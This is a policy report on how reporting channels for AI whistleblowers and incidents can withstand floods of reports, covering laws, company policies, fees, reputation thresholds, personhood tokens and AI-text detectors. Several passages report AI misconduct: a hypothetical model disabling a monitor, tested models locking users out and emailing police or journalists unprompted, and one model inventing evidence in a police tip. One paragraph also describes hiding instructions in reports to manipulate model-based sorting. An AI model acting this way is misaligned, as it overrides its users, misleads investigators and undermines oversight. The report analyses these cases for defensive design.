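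No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a section on retaliation. All three were still proposals on 20 August, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

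Among the companies, OpenAI has published the most. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff and contractors exchange anonymous messages with the compliance team through an "Integrity Line". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which covers the risks of its most capable models, has a separate procedure for reporting breaches. An update posted in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, noted that an earlier version didn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handled under unpublished policies. Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own in November 2025 and relied on Google's general code of conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

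| Inbox | Anonymous? | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's tool | Yes, with two-way messages | Within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| California attorney general's hotline | Not guaranteed | None in SB 53 |
| Large developers' internal channels under SB 53 | Yes | Monthly updates |
| OpenAI's line, for misconduct | Yes, with two-way messages | Acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days |
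| OpenAI's line, for AI safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |

AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and finds that none publishes what happens to the reports it receives. The AI Office doesn't say on its reporting tool's page how many reports it has received. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these inboxes are nearly empty or badly overloaded.

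### An engineer and a missing test result

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California remembers a March test in which a model switched off a monitoring program in seven of 50 runs. In May the company publishes a safety report in which it says it found no interference with monitoring in its tests. She was one of six people in a meeting where a manager said the March test was flawed and should be left out of the report. The manager may have been right, since a mistake in the test could have made the model look worse than it was.

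| What she believes | What she can offer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model switched off the monitor | The test's name, date and score, from memory | The developer's test logs |
| The safety report says otherwise | The published report | A comparison with the logs |
| A manager had the result left out | The names of the others in the meeting | Interviews and internal messages |
| The omission was misleading | Her professional opinion | An independent expert's view of the test |

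An engineer who reports her company can prove only what it has published, because the logs and messages are on its computers and she could be fired for copying them. OpenAI's policy, for example, lists taking documents outside its IT systems as theft "unless protected by law", and she may not know what that exception covers. If the company records who opens each file, even reopening a file to check a result could identify her.

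Giving her name could also cost her money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff were objecting to a similar clause that many had signed to be hired. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them saying that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

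California's law would help a whistleblower mainly after she had lost her job. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She could sue for damages, and the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. That fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

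A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed the three at the start of October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny it and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch and two co-authors, reports that one had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to the same commentary. Koch leads AIWI and is firmly on the researchers' side. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, so a colleague deciding whether to sign a report would have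 to act without knowing.

### What she needs from the reader

A whistleblower needs more protection than an anonymous form gives her. If she reports a March monitoring test that only six people know about, and the attorney general asks the company for that test, her managers will know that one of the six probably talked. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies can often work out who used an internal channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An investigator could instead ask for every test of that model, which perhaps 200 people know about. That would hide her better, but someone in an already overloaded office would have to read all the results.

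Whoever reads her report also has to be able to ask her questions. Her first message will probably be vague, because she is afraid of identifying herself and doesn't know which details matter. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Two-way messaging lets an investigator ask which version of the model she means, or whether anyone repeated the test. If she phones California's hotline without leaving a name or number, nobody can call her back.

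Only someone who understands such tests can judge whether seven failures in 50 are alarming, or whether the manager had a good reason to discard them. The Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies need access to that expertise. The company has it, but its experts may work for the manager the engineer is accusing. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomes OpenAI's decision to put its compliance team in charge of reports, but says it is unclear how independent that team is from executives and lawyers. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. It could help the engineer decide whether her worry is reasonable, though the experts can't make the company hand over its logs.

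How soon she hears back may depend on how the reader classifies her report. At OpenAI, it could count as a report of misconduct, because a misleading safety statement may break California law. The compliance team would then aim to reply within two business days. If the team treated it as a concern about a model's safety, no deadline would apply, and under the policy, the review wouldn't be a formal investigation. AIWI praises the deadlines, but they appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

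A backlog that delays replies from the AI Office could also lead some whistleblowers to go to journalists. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect them if they have already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. California's SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency, so an engineer there who gets no answer has fewer safe options.

A whistleblower will probably write to her employer first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their policies, cites SEC data in which three-quarters of whistleblowers who won awards had first tried to solve the problem internally. AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases. This second figure suggests that the internal inbox needs to be at least as safe as the government's. It doesn't prove that internal reporting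 is more dangerous, because most people who could suffer retaliation may have reported internally.

### Why the usual filters fit her badly

The conflict between keeping an inbox readable and hearing from people like her can be set out in four steps:

1. When reports arrive faster than people can examine them, the reader needs a cheap way to choose.
2. Cheap filters ask for a name, a good record or evidence that the reader can check quickly.
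3. Some of the insiders who know most can't safely provide any of these.
4. A reader who relies on such filters will therefore turn away some of the people the inbox exists to serve.

It is unknown whether the people who read reports from AI company insiders are already overloaded. If the AI Office gets five reports a week, it can examine them all and doesn't need a filter. But it can hardly check an anonymous sender's connection to a developer without learning who the sender is, so outsiders could send reports too. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in a year, which suggests that a few people could overload an inbox. SB 53's monthly updates would add to the work inside a company. If someone posing as an employee filed 1,000 reports and each update took six minutes, the company would spend 100 hours a month on updates until it closed the cases.

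One simple way to screen reports without requiring names, records or evidence is to ask the sender a question that a real employee could answer from memory, such as what the team called the March test. A fraudster using a language model would have to guess. The method works only if whoever reads the inbox can check the answer against the company's records or another insider's account. It would also exclude a genuine whistleblower who had lost access to the inbox or was too frightened to log in again.

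Insiders may sometimes be willing to give their names. The engineer might tell an investigator who she is if she trusted him to keep it from her employer. NASA's aviation reporting system works that way. California's state channels don't guarantee confidentiality, so she has less reason to risk it there. It would be harder for her to meet a requirement for a good record of past disclosures, since she may make only one in her career. She also couldn't rely on her reputation as an engineer without giving her name.

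A bug hunter can send a reproducer as evidence. If the model is on sale, an insider could similarly describe a test that anyone can run. But the March test may have used an unreleased version of the model, or tools that exist only inside the company. She can still give details that an investigator with the power to demand records could check. Her report would then pass a filter that requires specific claims, but not one that requires documents.

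An inbox for AI whistleblowers may be harder to flood than a bug bounty, because few people know enough about AI testing to write a convincing insider report. A language model can copy the vocabulary of developers' long published accounts of their tests, but it won't know the name of an unpublished test or who attended a meeting. An investigator who knows the company would spot many fakes, but an official with no background in AI might find a fake more impressive than a real engineer's few nervous sentences. The need for inside knowledge also doesn't stop former employees with a grudge, who know plenty of true details to put around a false accusation.

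Details that make a report convincing can also identify its author. Naming an internal test would help an engineer persuade an expert, but if only six people know the name, she may leave it out, which makes her report look more like a chatbot's. This conflict arises with any filter that requires proof in the first message, but it is weaker when a trusted reader can gather the proof over several exchanges.

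### Who could benefit from noise

A company that expected a damaging disclosure could send the regulator dozens of false ones that resembled it. After several reports of missing test results turned out to be invented, an investigator might not take the engineer's seriously. The company could also complain publicly about AI-written accusations, which would make any later accusation easier to dismiss. A competitor or a hostile government might instead use false reports to keep a developer's safety staff busy answering a regulator's questions.

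If the false reports led the regulator to require people to give their names, frightened insiders might stop reporting, and the company would benefit long after the false reports ended.

A company that tried this would take a considerable risk, because exposure could harm it more than the original disclosure, and whoever wrote or commissioned the fake reports could become a whistleblower too. But the broadband industry did pay for the campaign that sent millions of fake comments on net neutrality, even if the companies didn't know of the fraud. That campaign was meant to give the appearance of public support and didn't target whistleblowers.

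AI companies have opposed whistleblowers' interests. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblower policies, one company, which the article doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Neither action involved flooding an inbox, but both give a regulator reason to doubt that every developer wants its reporting channel to work well.

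### When the reporter is a model

An AI model may also report something without anyone asking it to. Anthropic described this behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 document about the model's tests. Testers gave the model access to a computer, showed it staged evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and told it to act boldly or take initiative. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test it wrote to American regulators to accuse a drug company of falsifying trial data. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

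Later tests suggest that the setting strongly affects whether a model reports misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged misconduct for a range of models and found that some model families reported it far more often than others. Telling a model to act morally increased reporting. Giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, reduced reporting.

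In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. The constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, but that for now Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out almost entirely. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is imperfect, mistakes could do harm, and institutions are not prepared for such reports.

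The best reason to accept reports from models is that a model may detect a problem no person has seen. Companies run more tests than their staff can read, and regulators can't easily see what happens inside a developer. If an AI agent had run the March test, it might have detected the seven failures before any engineer did. It would have had no salary or shares to lose by reporting them, and it could have attached the exact log. If the log is real and shows what the report describes, it is as useful to an investigator as one from a person.

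Mistakes are a serious problem, however, because developers run many copies of the same model. Suppose a model handles ten million office tasks a day and wrongly reports a crime in one of every 100,000. It would send 100 false reports a day, or 36,500 a year, which is more than the number of whistleblower tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. If a hundred copies misread the same kind of document, their reports would not corroborate one another. Someone could also plant forged files for a rival's AI agent to find and report. And models can invent evidence themselves, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in its tip to the Philadelphia police.

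The existing inboxes have no clear place for reports written by AI models. The AI Office's tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, and SB 53 protects employees. If a regulator opened its inbox to every model now, it would probably receive far more mistaken reports than valid ones. Still, discarding a report just because a model wrote it would be unwise, particularly if it came with a log that the regulator could check against the company's records.

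A model could instead alert someone at the company, who would check the evidence before anything reached a regulator. That would catch many mistakes, but it would achieve little in the engineer's case if the alert went to the manager who decided to leave the result out.

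## Which filters keep out noise, and which genuine reporters do they exclude?

At the FOSDEM conference, someone whose project had never paid for bug reports asked Stenberg how to stop the bad ones. According to Brockmeier, he replied that there were many ways, but each made it harder to submit any report. Anyone choosing a filter therefore needs to know who will find it hardest to get past. A rule that takes an experienced bug hunter five extra minutes could stop the engineer with the missing test result from writing at all.

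### Fees, deposits and rewards

A fee or deposit makes it unprofitable to send a report that is probably wrong. A commenter on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real flaw. Someone interested only in the money would then send a report only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. This would stop much of the junk, but also reports from a researcher whose hunches are right 30% of the time.

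In July 2025, Stenberg considered charging people a refundable fee to report flaws to curl. He thought a fee would probably slow people down significantly but would be rather hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. When he ended the bounty in January 2026, he added that charging people in many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputed card payments create work, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. He didn't rule out charging later, but curl hasn't tried it, so the case for a refundable fee there rests on arithmetic.

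curl's older records suggest another difficulty. In its first five and a half years, the bounty brought in 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 vulnerabilities and 92 ordinary bugs, and decided that 311 reports described no bug at all. If curl had taken deposits, it would have needed a rule for the 92 people who had found a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability. Keeping their money would have punished people who had helped. Keeping $50 from each of the other 311 would have raised only $15,550, but even a small sum gives the owner of a channel a reason to reject reports. A company that receives complaints about itself already has enough reasons.

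Deposits also favour people with money. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that paid barriers are hardest on people with lower incomes and don't stop the most profitable kinds of abuse. The engineer could afford a $50 deposit, but paying by card would leave a record of her name.

An owner can also remove the profit by not paying for true reports. Junk reports to curl faded within weeks after it ended its bounty, though better models may explain much of that. Stenberg also expected to lose some skilled professionals. By the time of the 477 reports, curl had paid $84,260 to 27 people, including $29,620 to the researcher Harry Sintonen for 25 flaws. Researchers who live on such payments may go elsewhere, although a few of curl's reporters had declined the money.

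Most channels for reporting AI incidents pay no reward, so they can't reduce noise by removing one. Whistleblower programmes that do pay could lose their best reports if they stopped, because the award may be what allows an insider to risk her career.

### Caps and penalties

A cap on reports per person works best when a few people send a large share of them. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its 27,000 whistleblower tips. A limit of ten a month each would have cut their combined tips to 240 and the total by about 44%. A cap does little about 1,000 people who send one report each, and people can get round it by opening more accounts. It can also hold up a lawyer, a union or an advice service that reports on behalf of many people, so it might be better for the channel to read the excess later than to delete it.

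Penalties deter people only if the channel's owner can identify them and they have something to lose. ICML could reject the papers of reviewers who broke its rules, but a person banned from curl could return the next day under another name. HackerOne lowers a researcher's reputation when a programme closes a report as "not applicable". Stenberg found that some people responded by arguing that he should close the report as "informative", which carries no penalty. The maintainers then had to deal with the argument as well as the report.

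A penalty for being wrong also punishes people who are honestly unsure. A researcher who sends ten reports, each with a 30% chance of being right, will on average alert the project to three real flaws and receive seven penalties. An insider who has seen only part of the evidence may stay silent rather than risk even one penalty. Penalising only lies is fairer, but someone then has to show that the sender knew the report was false, which takes longer than rejecting it.

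### Node.js asks for a good record

In early 2026, Node.js began to require a minimum score of 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that more than 30 reports had arrived between 15 December and 15 January, more than the team could handle. People with no score could still send a limited number of reports until 19 February, when the project closed the form to them too. They and anyone whose score is too low now have to join the Slack of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js, and write to one of the people who manage the project's security releases.

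*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an economic analysis by Friedman and Resnick that explains why newcomers fare worst. When new names are free, everyone has to distrust newcomers because any of them could be an old offender, and the honest ones lose out. The exception is a system that gives people a free name they can't replace. Node.js didn't give a reason for the February change, but a rule that rejects people with bad scores and admits people with none gives those with bad scores a reason to start again under a new name.

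The requirement did not bring the volume down to its old level. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) says Node.js received 352 reports on HackerOne in two years, or about 15 a month. The number rose 4.6-fold in February 2026, and 65 reports arrived in March, the first full month in which newcomers couldn't use the form. If the form worked as Node.js had announced, nearly all of those came from people with good records. Experienced researchers can use AI scanning tools too. There might have been even more reports without the requirement, but nobody has a comparison that would show it.

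A reporter's good record is also a weak guide to whether their next report will matter. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) wrote in its first-quarter update that most reports described bugs that were worth fixing but weren't vulnerabilities under the project's rules. A reputation threshold can therefore reduce noise and still leave the people who read the reports overloaded.

curl's payments give a rough idea of what such a threshold can cost. The project had paid for 69 flaws found by 27 people, so 27 of the payments (39%) were for the first flaw that someone had been paid for at curl. Some of those people already had good records from other programmes, so a threshold would have stopped fewer than 27. But a first-time reporter with a real flaw would have had to find the Slack channel or give up.

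### How someone can prove she is a person without giving her name

Checking identity documents makes it harder to open extra accounts and easier to punish liars, but it requires the engineer to reveal her identity, which is what she most wants to keep private. The checks are also becoming easier to fool. Adler and colleagues note that AI can increasingly produce faces and video that pass them, and that criminals can buy photographs of people holding their passports.

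Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which lets its holder show that she is a real person without revealing who she is. Each issuer, such as a government, gives a person at most one credential. Nobody can link the places where she uses it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, works out a version based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents by the end of December 2026. In a reporting channel it would work like this:

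1. The engineer's wallet shows an issuer that it holds a valid government credential. It doesn't send her name or date of birth, but it does create a pseudonym, which the issuer uses to count how many tokens she has had.
2. Her browser makes up a batch of random numbers, the tokens, and disguises each one.
3. The issuer signs the disguised numbers, up to a fixed limit.
4. Her browser removes the disguise and keeps the signed tokens.
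5. When she sends a report, her browser hands over one token. The channel checks the issuer's signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token there before.
6. After a set period the issuer changes its key, and any unused tokens expire.

The disguise provides the privacy and works with remainders. Suppose the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret (real keys have hundreds of digits). The browser picks 8 as its token and 10 as its disguise. It multiplies 8 by 10³ to get 8,000, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14. The issuer raises 14 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 20. The browser divides 20 by its disguise to get the signature, 2. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives the token, 8. The issuer has seen only 14 and 20, so it can't recognise the 8 and the 2 when they appear in a channel's records.

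### What such a token can't prove

A valid token means that a person with a credential submitted the report, though she may have let a program write and send it, as Porcelli's design allows. The token doesn't show that the report is true or that she works for the developer.

People can rent out their tokens. Idena, a network that verified its members with timed puzzles, kept bots out but still had this problem. Members could earn $2 to $14 every few weeks, and some handed control of their accounts to operators who at best paid them. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that 23 operators controlled about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that such limits hold only if people can't resell or share the credential and software can't generate it.

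Having to rent identities does make an attack more expensive. If a channel accepted one report per person and each identity cost $14 to rent, 1,000 false reports would cost about $14,000, compared with $500 in the earlier example, where each report cost 50 cents. That would stop most pranksters, but probably not a large company with something to hide.

The limit per person also doesn't work yet. Under current wallet plans, a user can delete her pseudonym and create another, so one person could collect several batches of tokens. Porcelli also expects issuers to set the limit well above what anyone needs for ordinary browsing, because the same tokens would have to serve every website. If that limit were 1,000, one person could send a regulator 1,000 reports. A channel would need an issuer that gave out far fewer tokens, or a pseudonym for each site that the user couldn't replace. No wallet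 offers the second option, which would be Friedman and Resnick's free but irreplaceable name.

The engineer would still have to be careful. The channel could see her network address unless she hid it with a tool such as Tor. If she collected tokens a minute before reporting, an issuer that shared its records with the channel could guess who she was. A token also identifies its issuer, so if each country had its own issuer, a Portuguese token might point to the only Portuguese person among the six in the meeting. The design also excludes anyone without an EU credential or a suitable phone, including most people at developers in California.

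World ID, a private scheme, is already used outside Europe as well. People can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan, and each company that uses the scheme chooses which of these it accepts, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Altman also runs OpenAI, so an employee reporting OpenAI might hesitate to use World ID, however strong its technical protections are.

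### Forms, reproducers and declarations

Filters based on a report's content don't depend on who sent it, so a stranger with good evidence can do as well as someone with a long record.

A structured form asks for the facts a reader needs and can limit the length of the answers. That would help with reports that are true but far too long, which Stenberg complained about in October. The clerk who saw her manager change the date on an invoice would probably write a better report if a form asked only what she saw, when, and who else was there. A chatbot can fill in the form too, so a form makes reports quicker to read but does less to keep out false ones. Compulsory questions also stop people who don't know the answers from reporting, unless "I don't know" is an option.

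A reproducer is a much stronger test. Under the Node.js policy on HackerOne, a report must be reproducible with standard open-source tools or point to the source code at fault. In the spring of 2026 the project began requiring examples in JavaScript, because volunteers had been translating examples from Python and other languages before they could check them. The OpenJS Foundation says this removed a whole category of wasted work, though it doesn't say how many hours.

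Senders can try to get round the rule by sending a script that only prints a fake crash message, so somebody still has to run each script against the real program. More often, as curl found with OSS-Scanner, the script works but the flaw hardly matters. The rule therefore filters out invented flaws but not minor ones. It also excludes people whose evidence can't be reproduced by a script. The engineer can't send a script that recreates a meeting, and a parent whose child received dangerous advice from a chatbot may not get the same answer twice.

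Asking people to declare whether they used AI is the weakest of these filters. It worked at curl for three or four reports. If admitting AI use leads to rejection, the rule mostly removes honest people. A declaration without a penalty can still be useful, for example to remind the sender to check the details before submitting.

### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught almost everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when a model imitated an author's style after reading five samples, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages overall, and about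 a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

Much larger tests also find few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram's newest version flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages. But it missed about 29% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so a channel that accepts reports in several languages would not filter them all equally well.

Results are much worse for text that a person wrote and a model improved. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts and had a model improve the prose. They also ran machine-written versions through a commercial tool that disguises them:

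| Text | Test | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | Epoch AI | 0% by Pangram and GPTZero, 4% by Originality.ai |
| Machine text from a simple prompt | Epoch AI | 99% to 100% |
| Machine text that imitates an author | Epoch AI | 82% to 90% |
| Published abstracts that a model had polished | Karr and colleagues | 64% to 80% by Pangram, 38% to 49% by GPTZero |
| Model-written abstracts after disguise | Karr and colleagues | 4% or less |

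The prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, so the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. Someone who only has a model fix her spelling may be safer than these figures suggest.

False alarms also depend on a detector's settings. Some detectors can label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when mixed results and low-confidence results both counted as AI. A cautious official might choose those settings because they seem stricter on cheats.

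Free AI detectors can wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native writers. Newer research has found large differences between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of the manuscripts, another flagged all of them, and a widely used free classifier flagged 93%.

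Commercial detectors, which Park and colleagues didn't test, generally do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (BFI, 2025), by University of Chicago researchers, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. A regulator with a small budget that picks a free tool could filter out many reports written by people.

A text's length may affect an AI detector's accuracy more than the writer's first language does. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported that the detector made significantly more mistakes on non-native writers' work only when the text was under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many tips are shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotes of people and software mistaking autistic people's writing for AI output, but notes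 that the evidence is much thinner than for second-language writers.

### Why authorship is the wrong thing to test

The AI-assisted reports that curl received were mostly accurate, so even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't show whether a report is true. An imperfect detector can also reject many genuine reports while appearing to work. Suppose an incident inbox receives 200 reports, of which 40 are genuine, and half of the genuine reporters used a chatbot to improve their wording. Chatbots wrote 120 of the 160 worthless reports, and people wrote the rest. A detector catches all 120, but it also flags 70% of the polished reports, a figure within the range that Karr and colleagues found for Pangram. It therefore rejects 14 of the 40 genuine reports, or 35%. The staff see only that the confirmed share of the reports reaching them has risen from 20% to 39%, so they will probably be pleased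 with the detector.

Now suppose the people who send junk start using a disguising tool. The detector catches about 5 of the 120 and still rejects the 14 genuine reports. The staff have 181 reports to read, of which 26 are genuine, so the confirmed rate is 14%, compared with 20% if they had used no detector.

An insider who had a model rewrite her report to hide her style may not know to disguise the result from a detector too. Detection makes more sense where the rule is about who or what wrote the text, as it was for ICML's reviewers, who had agreed to review without a model.

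### Grouping and sorting reports with software

Software that groups reports of the same problem can reduce the load without turning anyone away. Node.js received many near-identical reports in early 2026, which suggested to the OpenJS Foundation that the senders were using the same models or tools. Suppose its 65 reports in March had described 20 different problems, a full check took three hours, and recognising a duplicate took ten minutes. Grouping them would have cut the work from 195 hours to about 68, even if every report had been true.

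As with comments on a proposed rule, software that groups reports has to compare their content instead of their wording. For a bug, it can compare the line of code where the program fails. For an AI incident, it might compare the product, the date and the kind of harm. Here too, grouping fails when it hides the one report that contains something new.

A language model can also sort reports by how promising they look. Rafael Gonzaga, who works on security releases at Node.js, has built a tool that uses a model to compare each report with the project's definition of a vulnerability, previously accepted flaws and the history of similar reports. The tool gives the security team a confidence score and an estimate of severity. The team already uses it on real reports, although the version built into its release software is still in beta. The OpenJS Foundation hasn't said how often the scores agree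 with the team's verdicts or how many genuine reports get a low score. A tool that relies on past cases may do worst on a danger that nobody has reported before.

Evidence from related tasks gives little reason for confidence. If the journal run by AI agents had rejected every corrected draft that its model referees flagged, its miss rate would have been 63%. Anthropic's scanner classed far too many of its findings in curl as vulnerabilities. Neither case tested the sorting of incident reports, and the journal experiment was very small, so a regulator would have to measure the miss rate on its own reports.

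Ranking reports with an imperfect model may still be better than reading them in order of arrival. Suppose 100 reports arrive, 20 are genuine, and the staff have time to read 50. If they read in order of arrival, they will find about ten of the genuine ones. If a model puts 17 of the 20 in the top half and the staff read that half, they will find up to 17. Whether the owner calls this ranking or rejecting makes little difference, because the bottom half goes unread either way.

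The sender can also write for the model instead of the human reader. Someone could hide a line in a report that asks for a high score, since most models usually followed the instructions that ICML hid in papers. Repeatedly asserting that the matter is urgent might also work, because repeated assertions misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Removing hidden text helps only against the first trick. Having the model answer fixed questions, such as whether the report names a date and a product, is safer than asking for its overall assessment. The model also shouldn't have access to other people's reports while it reads a new one, in case a hidden instruction tells it to reveal who sent them.

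### More readers, and who pays for them

Hiring more readers excludes nobody and works whether the reports are good or bad, but it is expensive. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. If reports at Node.js take as long, the 65 that arrived in March needed between 98 and 780 hours, or somewhere between half a full-time job and five for that month. Stenberg's colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer has for the project that week.

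The people who benefit from the reports could pay. Thousands of companies depend on Node.js, but the project has no budget of its own, so its rewards for reports stopped when the Internet Bug Bounty paused. *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence* (Wagar-Dirks) describes a more useful kind of help, in which a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, pays for a security engineer. Ulises Gascón holds the post from June to December 2026. He also advises other projects in the foundation, including Express and Lodash, which reject 70% to 90% of the reports they receive.

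Grants and donation-funded bounties can end just when the volume of reports rises. A compulsory levy, such as the one New York may charge large AI developers, is more dependable. But its size shouldn't depend on how many reports the public sends about each company, because then every company would save money by discouraging reports.

### Thirteen filters and four reporters

The effects below assume that the channel gives people blocked by a filter no other way to report. The entries for personhood tokens and model sorting are the least certain, because both depend on systems that are new or unfinished.

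| Filter | What it reduces | Known researcher | First-time reporter | Anonymous insider | Member of the public without technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Noise | Passes | May give up if unsure or short of money | Payment may reveal her name | Likely to give up |
| No reward | Noise | May go elsewhere | Passes | Passes, unless she needs an award to take the risk | Passes |
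| Cap per person | Both, if a few people send most reports | May reach the limit | Passes | Passes, if the channel can count without names | Passes |
| Penalty for false reports | Noise | Takes fewer chances | May give up if unsure | Likely to give up | May give up |
| Reputation threshold | Noise | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Identity check | Noise | Passes | Usually passes | Likely to give up | Usually passes |
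| Personhood token | Both, if a few people send most reports | Passes with a credential | Passes with a credential | Passes with a credential, at some risk | Passes with a credential |
| Structured form | Reading time, little noise | Passes | Passes | Passes if she may leave gaps | Passes if they may leave gaps |
| Reproducer | Noise | Passes | Passes with enough skill | Usually fails | Fails |
| Declaration of AI use | Very little | Passes | Fails if honesty leads to rejection | Fails if honesty leads to rejection | Fails if honesty leads to rejection |
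| AI-text detector | Noise, until senders disguise it | May fail after using AI | May fail after using AI | May fail after hiding her style | May fail after getting help with English |
| Grouping and model sorting | Overload | Probably ranks high | Depends on the evidence | May rank low | May rank low |
| More readers | Overload | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

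## How could a channel for AI incidents and whistleblowers be built to withstand high volume?

A channel meant for both anonymous insiders and known researchers shouldn't apply the same checks to everyone, because an anonymous insider fails or gives up at most of the filters that a known researcher passes. A regulator could give each group a separate way to submit reports, with its own checks and its own time set aside for reading them. No AI regulator is known to have done all of this, but newsrooms, airports and the European Commission have tried some parts of it.

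### Four entrances, each with its own reading time

Suppose a regulator's staff can check 60 reports a week and divide that time among four entrances:

| Entrance | Reports to check each week | Checks reserved | What the sender provides | First sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mandatory reports | 5 | 10 | Company name and a contact who can answer questions | Software groups reports of the same event, and staff read every group |
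| Verified researchers | 5 | 10 | A name or established pseudonym, and evidence that staff can test | Staff try the evidence |
| Anonymous insiders | 5 | 10 | What they saw and how they know, but no name | A person reads every first message |
| The public | 20 | 30 | A short form that accepts "I don't know" | Software sets aside unpromising reports, and staff re-read a sample |

Suppose the public's reports triple, so that 60 of them need checking each week. The total rises to 75, 15 more than the staff can handle, and after ten weeks 150 reports are waiting. In a single queue, every new report, including an insider's, would wait about two and a half weeks. With reserved time, the reader for insiders still gets five reports a week and can check ten, so by the earlier queue formula an insider's report takes a fifth of a week on average. Staff at the three quieter entrances can help with the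 public's reports, as long as they return to their own when one arrives. New reports from the public then wait a little over three weeks instead of two and a half.

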